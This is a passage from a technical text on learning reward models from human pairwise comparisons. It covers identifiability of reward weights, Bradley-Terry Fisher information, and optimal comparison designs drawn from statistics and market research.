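In the example with two features, correctness and polish, the demonstrations (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3) differ only along the direction (1,1). Even unlimited comparisons of these demonstrations therefore determine only the sum of the two weights, which is 1.25. The true weights (1, 0.25) and the rival weights (0.25, 1) both have this sum, as do infinitely many others.

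The target difference is (4,1) − (3,3) = (1,−2). This is not a multiple of (1,1), so the comparisons can't identify the target contrast. If we assume that neither weight is negative, the contrast must lie between −2.5 and 1.25, so the probability that people prefer the new output to the best demonstration could be anywhere from 8% to 78%.

Now suppose that people also compare (1,0) with (0,1). Both are poor outputs, with true rewards of 1 and 0.25, and even the worst demonstration has a reward of 1.25. But they differ along (1,−1), and this supplies the missing direction:

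(1,−2) = −0.5 × (1,1) + 1.5 × (1,−1)

Under the true weights, people prefer (1,0) to (0,1) 68% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.75. The target contrast is therefore −0.5 × 1.25 + 1.5 × 0.75 = 0.5. Under the rival weights, people would prefer (1,0) only 32% of the time, and the same calculation would give −1.75. Comparing two outputs that nobody would want can therefore determine whether an output better than every demonstration should get a higher score.

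| Pairs compared | What unlimited comparisons determine | Target contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Correctness weight + polish weight = 1.25 | Not identifiable |
| (1,0) with (0,1) only | Correctness weight − polish weight = 0.75 | Not identifiable |
| Demonstrations, and (1,0) with (0,1) | Both weights | 0.5 |
| (1,0) with (0,2) only | Correctness weight − 2 × polish weight = 0.5 | 0.5 |

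Comparing (1,0) with (0,2) is enough alone to determine the target contrast, because their difference is (1,−2). This comparison does not determine either weight.

Identification does not correct the judges' mistakes. With the judges described earlier, who weight polish and correctness equally, the calculation would again give −1. The extra pair also cannot help with a feature it lacks. If (4,1) were the only output with humor, no combination of the compared differences would include humor, so its weight would remain unknown.

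### Rankings as cuts through the possible weights

Brown and colleagues study how much a developer can learn from a ranking when the person who supplies it makes no random errors. Their first proposition shows that a demonstration alone may determine little about the reward. A program has three actions, each leading to a different state, and an expert always takes the best one. A reward of 1 for the state the expert chooses and 0 for the other two fully explains this behavior, even if one of those two is far worse than the other. If conditions changed so that the expert's action no longer led to the good state, that reward would give the program no incentive to avoid the worst one. Ranking all three states forces the learned reward to assign different values to the two bad states, though it does not determine how large the difference is.

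The second proposition measures ambiguity as a volume of weight vectors of length at most 1. Each error-free choice of A over B rules out every set of weights that would score B higher, leaving only weights in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The reward ambiguity is the volume that remains after all such cuts. Knowing which policy is best provides a cut for every other policy. A full ranking of the policies provides those same cuts and possibly more, so it never leaves more ambiguity. The comparison is sound, but a developer trying to go beyond the demonstrations does not have a ranking of every policy, which would already include the best one.

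Brown and colleagues state in a corollary that removing x% of the ambiguity takes log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) randomly chosen half-spaces. By this formula, seven comparisons remove 99%. The proof assumes that a comparison is equally likely to eliminate any of the wrong weights, so that each new comparison eliminates half of those that remain, but weights close to the true ones survive most comparisons. With two features and random directions, the share that survives k comparisons averages 1/(k + 1), so it takes 99 comparisons to remove 99% on average. With many features, most wrong weights are nearly perpendicular to the true ones, and the first few comparisons come closer to halving the ambiguity.

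In the example, demonstration pairs narrow down the weights much less than random pairs do. Choosing (2,2) over (1,1) shows that the two weights have a positive sum, and choosing (3,3) over either of them shows the same thing. The first comparison halves the ambiguity, and later ones don't reduce it further, even if people supply more demonstrations along the same line.

| Error-free comparisons | Ambiguity left by the corollary | Average left by random pairs, two features | Left by demonstration pairs in the example |
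|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 6.3% | 50% |

About 40% of the weights consistent with the demonstration pairs rank the new output above the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can't sample random half-spaces in practice, and they use noisy copies of the demonstrator to produce more varied pairs.

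Error-free choices also give less information than the Bradley-Terry model extracts from noisy ones. Suppose people always choose (1,0) over (0,1). This shows that correctness has more weight than polish, but the new output is better only if correctness has more than twice as much. Weights of 1 and 0.6 would agree with every choice and still put the new output 0.2 below the best demonstration. With noise, the frequency of each choice shows the size of the gap as well as its direction. Without noise, the developer can be sure that the new output is better only if the target difference can be built from winner-minus-loser differences without negative multipliers. The combination above needs a multiplier of −0.5, so it doesn't meet this condition, but an error-free choice of (1,0) over (0,2) would.

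### Ambiguities that leave the best policy unchanged

Some ambiguity about the reward function is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward function partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well even with infinite data. They then ask whether these functions all lead to the same result in the developer's intended use. For example, if a system could produce only the three demonstrations, the true and rival weights would both select (3,3), so the developer would not need to choose between them. If the system could also produce (4,1), the true weights would select it, but the rival weights would still select (3,3).

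Skalse and colleagues work out what comparisons leave undetermined about the reward in tasks with many steps. Suppose people compare whole courses of action, called trajectories, and choose between them with Bradley-Terry noise. One remaining ambiguity is potential shaping, which assigns a credit to every state, then adds the discounted credit of the next state to each step's reward and subtracts the credit of the current one. Over a whole trajectory, the credits in the middle cancel. If every starting state has the same credit, every trajectory's total reward shifts by the same amount, so neither the comparisons nor the best policy changes.

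The other ambiguity is that steps the program can't reach from any starting state can have any reward. This is harmless as long as those steps stay out of reach. If people can also compare fragments of any length, including single steps, their choices determine the reward of every possible step. The problem in *Parenting* arises because its recordings all have the same length, a case that Skalse and colleagues leave for future work.

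Demonstrations leave the reward more ambiguous than comparisons do. The trajectories of an expert who always acts optimally are more ambiguous than almost any other kind of data that Skalse and colleagues consider, which agrees with Brown and colleagues' second proposition. But even error-free comparisons determine only an order. They can show that A is better than B and B is better than C, but not whether getting B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C. A program whose actions have uncertain results may need to know this to find the best policy.

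Skalse and colleagues conclude that, for most kinds of data in a fixed environment, the ambiguity does not prevent a developer from finding the best policy. But they assume infinite data on every trajectory the program could follow. A developer who has compared only demonstrations has much less data, and any output better than the demonstrations is among the trajectories nobody compared.

The conclusion also depends on the environment staying the same. Suppose an action leads equally often to two states, and we can infer from a demonstrator's behavior only that the action's average reward is 1. The two states could have rewards of 1 and 1, or 5 and −3. If the action always leads to the second state in a new environment, its reward there could be 1 or −3. Skalse and colleagues prove that with this kind of ambiguity, the learned reward of an action can take any value wherever the action's consequences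 have changed. The proof requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to.

Combining two kinds of data can reduce ambiguity when each determines something the other leaves open. In the example, comparing the demonstrations narrows the possible weights to one line, and comparing (1,0) with (0,1) narrows them to another. The two lines cross at the true weights.

### What the choice model takes for granted

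All these calculations assume that a given reward gap has the same effect on people's choices in every pair. This may not hold if judges pay less attention to some pairs. Suppose they care little which of two poor outputs wins, and this halves the effect of the reward gap between (1,0) and (0,1). They would then choose (1,0) 59% of the time instead of 68%. The developer would infer a gap of 0.375 and estimate the target contrast at −0.06, which puts the new output slightly below the best demonstration. A developer who relies on poor outputs to learn about good ones therefore needs judges to compare the poor ones carefully.

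*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this problem. If attention and people's default tendencies can vary freely from pair to pair, any set of rewards can explain the observed choices. If only attention can vary, any rewards that put the compared outputs in the right order can explain those choices. A larger network or more comparisons of the same kind would not help. The result is this severe because it allows a separate adjustment for every pair. A developer who could measure attention, or tie it to a few known causes, would have a narrower range of explanations to consider.

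Judgments of single outputs can remove some ambiguity that comparisons leave. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each output an average reward and a spread, which reflects how much people's opinions of it vary. Comparisons can't determine both, since doubling all the averages and spreads would not change any choice. The paper proposes collecting judgments of whether each output meets each of two fixed standards. The probabilities of meeting the two standards determine the average and the spread, but only for outputs of the kinds that appear in the data.

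### When the features are learned

The rule for linear rewards applies directly if a developer freezes a language model's internal features and fits only the final layer. Even then, the comparisons leave some directions in the weights undetermined if there are more features than independent feature differences between the compared outputs. If the developer trains the whole network, the features change along with the weights. Han and colleagues handle this by replacing the difference in features with a list of how much the predicted reward gap between two outputs would change with a slight change in each parameter. The rule then holds only for small changes around one set of parameters. Several distant sets may fit the comparisons equally well, so Han and colleagues have to assume that one set is best.

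A flexible network can also fit the comparisons with a curved reward function. In the example, suppose the learned reward stops increasing once correctness reaches 3. It matches the true reward on the three demonstrations and on (1,0) and (0,1), because none of them has correctness above 3. But it gives the new output, (4,1), a reward of 3.25, which is less than the best demonstration's 3.75. The pair of poor outputs determined how the new output ranks against the demonstrations only because the reward was assumed to be linear. Without that assumption, the new output's score depends on how the network extrapolates.

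Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much this can vary. They trained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each copy into five reward models using the same preference data. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest model size they trained this way, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when reward models chose the best of 16 new outputs, two built on different copies disagreed more than half the time, for both summaries and chatbot answers. Some of these disagreements may have been between outputs of nearly equal quality, and limited data probably caused others. The models also disagreed more about a policy's outputs after reinforcement learning, especially under a light KL penalty, as one would expect if the comparisons had not determined the scores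 of unfamiliar outputs.

A developer can therefore train several reward models and treat disagreement about a new output as a warning that the data may not determine its score. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data do determine it. Reward models built on the same copy agreed more often than those built on different copies, although all were trained on the same comparisons. Even models built on different copies shared some errors, such as favoring formulaic answers.

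## How much one comparison tells

Identifiability concerns what a developer would learn from unlimited comparisons. In practice, they can collect only a limited number of labels, and some pairs provide much more information per label than others. In the example with two features, 100 comparisons of (3,3) with (1,1) give as precise an estimate of the sum of the two weights as 162 comparisons of adjacent demonstrations, such as (2,2) with (1,1).

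### The information in one answer

Statisticians measure how much an observation tells about unknown parameters by its Fisher information. Suppose a person compares outputs A and B. Let x be the difference between their feature vectors, so that the reward gap is w · x, and let p be the Bradley-Terry probability that the person chooses A. Let y be 1 if they choose A and 0 if they choose B. When the weights change slightly, the logarithm of the probability of the person's answer changes at the rate

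(y − p) x

At the true weights this slope averages zero, because y averages p. The Fisher information is the average of the slope multiplied by itself. Since (y − p)² averages p(1 − p), the information in one comparison is

I = p(1 − p) x xᵀ

where x xᵀ is the outer product, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th entries of x. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply this formula to reward models for language-model outputs. The information from independent comparisons adds up, and with many comparisons the inverse of the total approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. For a single unknown quantity, the standard error is about one divided by the square root of the total information.

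The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the answer. It is 0.25 for a toss-up, 0.09 when one output wins 90% of the time, and 0.01 when it wins 99%. A predictable answer rules out few sets of weights. Shen and colleagues compare asking for one to watching a chess game between a world champion and a novice, which reveals little about how good either player is.

The factor x xᵀ grows with the square of the feature difference. If the weight on correctness is wrong by 0.1, the predicted reward gap is wrong by 0.1 for outputs one unit of correctness apart and by 0.3 for outputs three units apart, so the error is easier to detect with the wider pair.

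The formula accounts only for random error, not for mistakes that judges share.

### When a toss-up is best

The two factors often conflict, because outputs that differ more in features usually differ more in reward, which makes the answer easier to predict. Which factor matters more depends on what the developer can vary.

For a fixed difference in the feature of interest, a comparison gives the most information when each output is equally likely to be chosen. Suppose the developer knows that the weight on correctness is 1 and wants to learn the weight on polish, which is 0.25. One output has four more units of polish than the other. If the outputs are equally correct, the comparison gives 3.1 units of information about the polish weight. If the less polished output has one more unit of correctness than the other, the rewards are equal and the information rises to 4. If it instead has four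 more units, it nearly always wins and the information falls to 0.7. Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, similarly uses one attribute to adjust the probabilities of people's choices.

The same reasoning applies to exams. Stanford's course slides, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, model the chance of a right answer as depending on the student's ability plus a known term for how easy the question is. The most informative question is one the student has an even chance of answering correctly. Likewise, if outputs have no features and a developer wants to place a new output among old ones with known rewards, the best comparison is with an old output that is equally good.

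### When a 92% favorite is best

The result changes if the developer can increase the feature difference along one direction. The demonstrations in the example lie along (1,1), so comparing them gives information only about the sum of the weights, which is 1.25. If two outputs are t steps apart on this line, their reward gap is 1.25t and the information about the sum is t² p(1 − p). The table includes points on the line beyond the three demonstrations.

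| Pair | Reward gap | Chance that the better output wins | p(1 − p) | Information about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) with (1,1) | 1.25 | 78% | 0.173 | 0.17 |
| (3,3) with (1,1) | 2.5 | 92% | 0.070 | 0.28 |
| (4,4) with (1,1) | 3.75 | 98% | 0.022 | 0.20 |
| (5,5) with (1,1) | 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 0.11 |

Going from one step to two multiplies t² by four and cuts the variance of the answer by only 60%, so the information rises. Beyond two steps, the variance falls faster than t² grows, so the information falls. On this line, the two answers are equally likely only when the outputs are identical, and that comparison gives no information.

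To find the peak, write u for the reward gap. The information is proportional to u² p(1 − p), and the derivative of its logarithm is 2/u − (2p − 1). Since 2p − 1 equals tanh(u/2) in the Bradley-Terry model, the information peaks where

u · tanh(u/2) = 2

The best gap is about 2.4, at which the better output wins about 92% of the time. In *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues derived this result for surveys of travel choices. They found the same gap is best for any number of features, as long as the designer can choose the feature differences freely.

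They also reported a limit on precision, without a formal proof. However well a developer chooses n comparisons, the estimate of a weight can't exceed about 0.66√n times its standard error. The limit follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and also holds for any contrast. For the target contrast in the example, which is 0.5, getting an estimate twice its standard error therefore takes at least nine or ten comparisons. Comparing the new output (4,1) directly with the best demonstration (3,3) takes about 68, because the gap of 0.5 is far below 2.4. Comparing (3,0) with (0,6) triples that feature difference and takes about 12, although both outputs are worse than the best demonstration. These figures use a large-sample approximation, which is rough for a dozen labels, and assume that the reward is linear over the wider range.

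### Labeling the pair the model is least sure of

A common rule, called uncertainty or entropy sampling, is to label the pairs for which the model's predicted probability is closest to 50%. This would be right if the feature difference were the same size in every candidate pair. Otherwise the rule may favor near-duplicates, whose labels are uncertain because the two outputs barely differ.

The rule confuses uncertainty about the label with uncertainty about the weights. A label can be unpredictable even to someone who knows the weights exactly, and then it teaches nothing. The Stanford slides separate the two kinds of uncertainty with a quantity called mutual information:

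information = uncertainty about the label now − average uncertainty about the label if the weights were known

Suppose the developer has compared the demonstrations many times and considers the true weights (1, 0.25) and the rival weights (0.25, 1) equally likely. The table shows how many bits of information one comparison gives about which set is right, where one bit would settle the question.

| Pair | Chance that the first output wins, true weights | Rival weights | Average prediction | Information (bits) |
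|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) with a copy of itself | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| (1,0) with (0,1) | 68% | 32% | 50% | 0.09 |
| (3,0) with (0,3) | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.55 |
| (3,3) with (1,1) | 92% | 92% | 92% | 0 |

Entropy sampling ranks the first three pairs equally, but the third is about six times as informative as the second, and the first provides no information. A pair is most informative when the two sets of weights make confident but conflicting predictions. A developer with a single fitted model would not see this conflict. If that model's weights were halfway between the two sets, it would predict 50% for all three pairs.

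Shen and colleagues tested several rules for choosing which pairs of answers to label, using two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness and three open language models. A separate reward model stood in for the human judges. One rule picked pairs with predictions closest to 50%, another picked pairs with the largest predicted gaps, and a third considered only the feature differences. Reward models trained on pairs chosen with the full information formula ranked answers more accurately for the same number of labels, picked better answers out of 500, and gave steadier results.

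The full rule's advantage over entropy sampling could have more than one cause, because the full rule also avoids choosing many pairs that point in the same direction. The rule based on feature differences avoids this too, so its weaker results are better evidence that p(1 − p) matters. Entropy sampling improved the most when the researchers allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts, perhaps because such answers differ more, so a predicted toss-up is less likely to be a pair of near-duplicates.

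### Utility balance in choice experiments

Market researchers faced the same problem earlier, in surveys that ask people to choose between products. They call an option's reward its utility, and a choice is utility-balanced if its options are about equally attractive. Researchers had traditionally designed these surveys as if every weight were zero, which makes every choice look balanced. In *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, Huber and Zwerina (1996) used rough guesses of the weights to design surveys with more balanced choices. In five applications, this cut the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10% to 50%.

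Toner and colleagues concluded that choices near 50/50 are not particularly desirable. This seems to contradict Huber and Zwerina, but the results are compatible because the researchers varied different things. Huber and Zwerina swapped and relabeled a given set of attribute levels, so they could make choices more balanced without shrinking the differences much. Toner and colleagues could also change the levels themselves, which let them make the differences larger.

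Huber and Zwerina traded balance off against three other goals: making attributes vary independently, showing each level equally often, and having the options in a choice share as few levels as possible. Sharing few levels keeps feature differences large. Hauser and Toubia (2005) report in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* that one of the improved designs had 11 balanced pairs out of 15, compared with none in the standard design. Bliemer and Rose (2021) point out in *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments* that a design can't be both perfectly balanced and have fully independent attributes unless all the weights are zero.

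Hauser and Toubia show that balance does harm when people rate how strongly they prefer one option instead of choosing between the two. The information in a rating does not depend on p(1 − p), so balance brings no benefit, and it restricts the feature differences to directions in which the reward does not change. In their simulations, a popular survey method that sought balanced pairs for rating was 26.5% less efficient than a standard design. For choices, they prove that the best design by one common measure of precision becomes more balanced as people answer more accurately. Accurate judges pick the better option nearly every time unless the gap is small, so more of their answers add little information when gaps are wide.

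### Why the best pair depends on the unknown weights

The information formula contains p, which depends on the weights the developer is trying to learn. As Röttger and colleagues explain, a design is therefore only locally optimal, meaning best for one particular set of weights. In the example, where the weights sum to 1.25, comparing (3,3) with (1,1) gives more information about the sum than comparing adjacent demonstrations does. If the weights summed to 2.5, it would give less, with 0.03 units compared to 0.07 for the adjacent demonstrations.

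A wrong guess can greatly reduce the information. If the true reward gap is half the ideal 2.4, the comparison gives 58% of the maximum information for that direction, compared with 42% if the gap is twice the ideal. Overshooting loses more information, which fits Toner and colleagues' advice to assume weights somewhat larger than one expects to find, since larger assumed weights lead to narrower pairs.

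Bliemer and Rose instead recommend assuming weights at or near zero when little is known about them. Both options in every pair are then treated as equally likely to be chosen, and the pairs with the widest differences score highest in the formula. In their example survey about laptops, the most efficient set of nine comparisons used the middle price and the middle storage size only once each. To avoid lopsided choices, they exclude pairs in which one laptop is at least as good as the other in every respect. A developer can also average the information over a range of plausible weights, or estimate the weights from a small pilot. Huber and Zwerina found that their gains shrank but remained substantial when the guessed weights were badly wrong.

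This dependence is awkward for the target contrast because the developer is most uncertain about outputs unlike any that people have compared. A pair chosen with the rival weights in mind may be a poor choice under the true weights. One solution is to choose pairs in stages and update the weights after each stage.

### When judges are careless

Like the earlier calculations, the formula assumes that people take equal care with every pair. If carelessness halves the effect of the reward gap in near-ties, each near-tie gives a quarter as much information, so the developer needs four times as many labels.

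Researchers disagree about whether people take less care with near-ties. Hauser and Toubia cite earlier work suggesting that people spend more time on near-ties and make fewer errors. In their analysis of ratings of laptop bags, however, response error was 16% larger when the survey was designed to produce near-ties. People may behave differently when choosing than when rating. A developer could let judges declare a tie so that they don't have to guess. Bush, Burgess and Street, in *Optimal Designs for Stated Choice Experiments that Incorporate Ties*, show that the designs that are best without this option remain best with it.

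Judges' random mistakes reduce the information most for pairs in which one output is much better, even if the model allows for random answers, as Christiano and colleagues' model did. If 10% of answers are random, comparing (3,3) with (1,1) gives 0.15 units of information about the sum of the weights instead of 0.28, while comparing adjacent demonstrations gives 0.13 instead of 0.17. The ideal gap falls from 2.4 to about 2, where the better output wins about 84% of the time. If judges instead notice that (3,3) is better than (1,1) on both features and never choose wrongly, the model will overestimate the weights, because it predicts that the worse output will win 8% of the time.

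Widening the difference between two outputs can also make them harder to compare. In the example, if doubling the difference halves the effect of each unit of reward on people's choices, the wider pair gives no more information than the narrower one.

Toner and colleagues found something similar when they surveyed University of Leeds staff about parking. Staff compared parking options that differed in cost, walking time and time spent searching for a space. In theory, a design based on the 92% result should have raised the ratio of each estimate to its standard error by 48% to 106% over a standard design, but the actual gains were 4% to 55%. The weights estimated from the new design were about a third as large as those from the standard design, which suggests noisier answers. Toner and colleagues suspect that people found the unrounded numbers harder to use or didn't take the extreme options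 seriously.

The number of differing attributes probably matters too. Bliemer and Rose describe several studies in which people's choices became noisier as options had more attributes, including one where the number of attributes had a larger effect than any other aspect of the design. One remedy is to show only some attributes in each choice, which makes the choice easier but less informative, so the survey needs more responses. A developer comparing written answers can't hide their attributes this way, but could edit one answer so that the pair differs widely in one or two respects and hardly at all in the rest.

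## Criteria for a good set of comparisons

A developer dividing a budget of labels among pairs has to judge the design as a whole, meaning the share of comparisons that goes to each possible pair, because the value of a label on one pair depends on which comparisons people have already made. If they have already compared the most informative pair many times, another label on it may be less useful than a first label on a pair whose outputs differ along another direction. Statisticians use several criteria to judge designs, and these can favor quite different ones.

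### Five criteria

A design's Fisher information matrix adds up the information from every pair, weighted by the pair's share w of the comparisons:

M = Σ w p(1 − p) x xᵀ

As before, x is the difference between two feature vectors. After n comparisons, the estimate of the contrast for x has a variance of about xᵀM⁻¹x / n. One design is clearly better than another if it gives every contrast a smaller variance, but this is rare because labels used for one contrast are not available for others. A criterion reduces M to a single number so that designs can be ranked.

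| Criterion | What the best design does | Question it answers about the reward model | What it neglects |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Maximizes the determinant of M | How large is the region of weights that fit the data? | A single contrast that stays imprecise |
| A | Minimizes the trace of M⁻¹ | How large is the typical error in a weight? | A large error in one weight, if the others are small |
| E | Maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of M | How large is the error in the worst combination of weights? | Whether anyone needs that combination |
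| G | Minimizes the largest p(1 − p) xᵀM⁻¹x over the candidate pairs | How unreliable is the worst prediction of a choice? | Pairs outside the candidate pool |
| V | Minimizes the average xᵀM⁻¹x over a chosen list of pairs | How precise are the predicted reward gaps on average? | Rare pairs and pairs not on the list |

*Using graphs to find the best block designs* (Bailey and Cameron, 2011) explains that D stands for determinant, A for average and E for extreme. The weights that fit the data about equally well form an ellipsoid around the best estimate. A D-optimal design minimizes the ellipsoid's volume, which makes the weights jointly precise, but a very thin ellipsoid can have a small volume and still be long in one direction. An A-optimal design minimizes the average variance of the estimated weights, and an E-optimal design minimizes the variance of the least precisely estimated combination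 of weights, which lies along the ellipsoid's longest axis.

The G and V criteria measure uncertainty in the reward model's predictions instead of its weights. Under G, the best set of comparisons minimizes the largest prediction variance in the pool of candidate pairs. Under V, it minimizes the average prediction variance over a list the developer draws up, such as pairs of outputs the trained system is likely to produce.

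A and E also depend on the units of the features. Suppose a developer has two candidate pairs. The outputs in one pair differ by one unit of correctness, and those in the other differ by one unit of polish. The true weights are 1 for correctness and 0.25 for polish. The developer then changes the polish scale so that one old unit equals ten new ones, which reduces the weight on polish to 0.025. The table gives the share of comparisons that each criterion assigns to the correctness pair.

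| Criterion | Polish on the original scale | Polish on the finer scale |
|---|---|---|
| D | 50% | 50% |
| A | 53% | 92% |
| E | 56% | 99% |
| G | 50% | 50% |
| V, averaged over the two pairs | 53% | 53% |

On the finer scale, any error in the polish weight is a tenth as large, so under A and E nearly all the labels shift to correctness, even though the outputs and people's choices haven't changed. According to Bailey and Cameron, industrial statisticians have tended to prefer D for this reason. The scale of a neural network's internal features is largely arbitrary, so A and E are poor criteria for its weights. They make more sense when outputs have no features and each has its own reward, because all the rewards are on the same scale.

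### When D-optimal and G-optimal designs coincide

D and G agree in the table because of a theorem that Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1960. If the reward model has k free parameters, a design is D-optimal exactly when every candidate pair satisfies

p(1 − p) xᵀM⁻¹x ≤ k

The left side, divided by n, is the variance of the predicted choice probability relative to the variance of a single label. For any design that determines all the parameters, the weighted average of the left side over the design's own comparisons is k, because it equals the trace of M⁻¹M. The largest value is therefore at least k. A D-optimal design has a largest value of exactly k, so it is also G-optimal.

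The equivalence is exact when the shares can take any value, but only approximate with a small budget, where each pair gets a whole number of labels. Both criteria must also use the same pool of pairs, and G must include the factor p(1 − p). If the developer minimized the largest variance of the reward gap itself, the correctness pair would get 56% of the comparisons instead of 50%. Because p depends on the unknown rewards, the two criteria agree only for the rewards the developer assumes.

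A developer can also use the theorem to test a design by computing the left side for every candidate pair. Any pair with a value above k needs more labels. In a D-optimal design, every pair that gets labels has a value of exactly k.

### The information matrix as a graph

When outputs have no features, a design is a weighted version of the comparison graph. Röttger and colleagues show that the information matrix is then the graph's Laplacian. Each line of the graph has weight w p(1 − p), where w is the pair's share of the comparisons and p(1 − p) is the information in each one. The matrix entry for two different outputs is minus the weight of the line between them, and the diagonal entry for an output is the total weight of its lines.

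Every row of a Laplacian sums to zero, which reflects the constant that comparisons can't determine. The determinant of the whole matrix is therefore zero, and the D criterion would be useless. Fixing one output's reward at zero removes its row and column, and by a theorem of Gustav Kirchhoff the determinant of what remains is

det = Σ (over spanning trees) Π (over lines in the tree) w p(1 − p)

A spanning tree is a set of comparisons that connects all the outputs without forming a loop. It contains the fewest comparisons needed to work out every reward gap. A D-optimal design maximizes the total weight of these trees. If the graph is in separate pieces, it has no spanning trees and the determinant is zero.

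The same graph shows how precisely each gap is estimated. Bailey and Cameron treat it as an electrical network in which a line with more information has less resistance. The variance of the estimated gap between two outputs is proportional to the resistance between them, which is lower when several routes connect them than when a single long chain does. For outputs without features, an A-optimal design minimizes the sum of the resistances over all pairs.

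### Three outputs with equal reward gaps

Suppose three outputs have rewards of 2g, g and 0. Let a be the share of comparisons for each of the two neighboring pairs and b the share for the best against the worst, so that 2a + b = 1. Write λ₁ for the value of p(1 − p) at a gap of g, and λ₂ for its value at 2g. The graph has three spanning trees, one for each way of leaving out a pair, and the determinant is

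a²λ₁² + 2abλ₁λ₂

Substituting b = 1 − 2a and setting the derivative to zero gives a = λ₂ / (4λ₂ − λ₁). This leaves something for the pair of best and worst only if λ₂ is more than half of λ₁. In the Bradley-Terry model, λ₂/λ₁ = (1 + cosh g) / (2 cosh² g), so the condition becomes

cosh² g < 1 + cosh g

The two sides are equal when cosh g is about 1.618, the golden ratio, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.06.

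| Gap g | Better neighbor wins | Best beats worst | Share of each neighboring pair | Share of best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 36% | 29% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 47% | 6% |
| 1.06 | 74% | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 95% | 50% | 0% |

As the reward gap between the best and worst outputs grows, people's choices between them become too predictable to be worth paying for. The developer can still calculate that gap by adding the two gaps between neighboring outputs. The earlier result favoring comparisons in which one output wins 92% of the time doesn't apply here, because without features, a wider reward gap doesn't come with a larger feature difference.

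### Designing for unknown rewards

The right shares in the table depend on g, which the developer doesn't know. Graßhoff and Schwabe (2006), in *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model*, fully characterized the best designs for some simple cases and found that their structure changes substantially with the unknown rewards. They propose maximin efficient designs instead, which maximize worst-case efficiency. A design with 50% efficiency needs twice as many comparisons as the best design.

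If a developer knows the order of three outputs and that the gaps between their rewards are equal, but not how wide the gaps are, each neighboring pair should get 46% of the comparisons and the remaining pair 8%. This design's D-efficiency never falls below 92%. A developer who doesn't know the order has no reason to treat any pair differently, so the maximin design splits the comparisons equally. Its efficiency can fall to 67%, which is still a modest loss for a developer who knows nothing about the rewards.

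Splitting comparisons equally among all pairs becomes less efficient as the number of outputs grows. With four outputs, an equal split can need twice as many comparisons as the best design, according to *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019). In one of the paper's examples, the rewards are 0, 0.5t, t and 1.25t. The best design uses all six pairs until t reaches about 1.4, then five pairs until about 2.1, four until about 2.9, and three after that.

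Röttger and colleagues measured the loss in a simulation where people choose the best of three outputs from a pool of six. They drew the rewards from a normal distribution. Splitting the comparisons equally among all 20 possible sets of three had an average efficiency of 99% when the standard deviation of the rewards was 0.5, 89% when it was 1, and 54% when it was 2. When it was 2, the best designs used about six of the 20 sets.

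They also examined the schedule of 633 matches in the Indian Premier League, a cricket competition. The schedule was 78% efficient for learning the strength of the 13 teams, compared with 99% for an equal split over all pairs. The teams were fairly evenly matched, so almost every pairing was informative, and an uneven schedule did more harm than ignoring the teams' strengths would have done. An equal split is therefore a sensible start when the candidate outputs are likely to be close in quality, but when they differ widely, it wastes many labels on comparisons with predictable results.

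### Chains and well-connected graphs

With m outputs, it takes at least m − 1 pairs to determine all the gaps. Statisticians call a design with exactly m − 1 pairs saturated. Kahle and colleagues prove that the graph of a saturated D-optimal design is always a path, in which each output is compared only with the ones just before and after it, and that every pair gets an equal share of the comparisons. A star, in which one output is compared with each of the others, is never D-optimal with four or more outputs.

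To see why, suppose an output is compared with three others. At least two of them must be on the same side of it, both better or both worse. People could compare the further of these two with the nearer one instead of with the original output. The graph would still connect all the outputs, but the choice would be less predictable, so the determinant would rise. Repeating this step eventually produces a path that follows the order of the rewards. For any number of outputs with equal gaps in reward, the path becomes D-optimal at the same threshold as for three outputs, when the better neighbor wins about 74% of the time.

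Shah and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They study the total squared error of d estimated rewards after n comparisons, assuming that the rewards lie within a fixed range and that the developer chooses the pairs in advance. The worst-case error is of order d²/n if people compare all pairs equally often or if the graph is a star. If the graph is a path, it is at least of order d³/n. To keep this error the same when the number of outputs doubles, the developer therefore needs about four times as many comparisons in the first two cases, and at least eight times as many on a path.

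The two results differ partly because they use different criteria. When every comparison carries the same information, all spanning trees have the same determinant, so a path and a star are equally good under D. But Bailey and Cameron show that only stars are A-optimal and E-optimal among these trees. On a path, an error in any estimated gap carries over to every output beyond it. With ten equally good outputs and 1,000 comparisons, the estimated gap between the two ends of a path has a standard error of 0.57, compared with 0.27 for two outer outputs of a star and 0.19 for any two outputs when people compare all 45 pairs.

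The results also make different assumptions about the rewards. A path is D-optimal only when neighboring rewards are well apart, so a longer path needs a wider range. Twenty outputs spaced 1.06 apart span about 20 units, and the best would practically never lose to the worst. Shah and colleagues hold the range fixed, which forces the rewards closer together as outputs are added. If ten outputs are 1.5 apart, a path in order of reward beats a star even at estimating the gap between the best and worst outputs. A star centered on the fifth-best output would need about 37 times as many comparisons to estimate that gap equally well, because comparing the center with the outputs furthest from it in reward gives almost no information.

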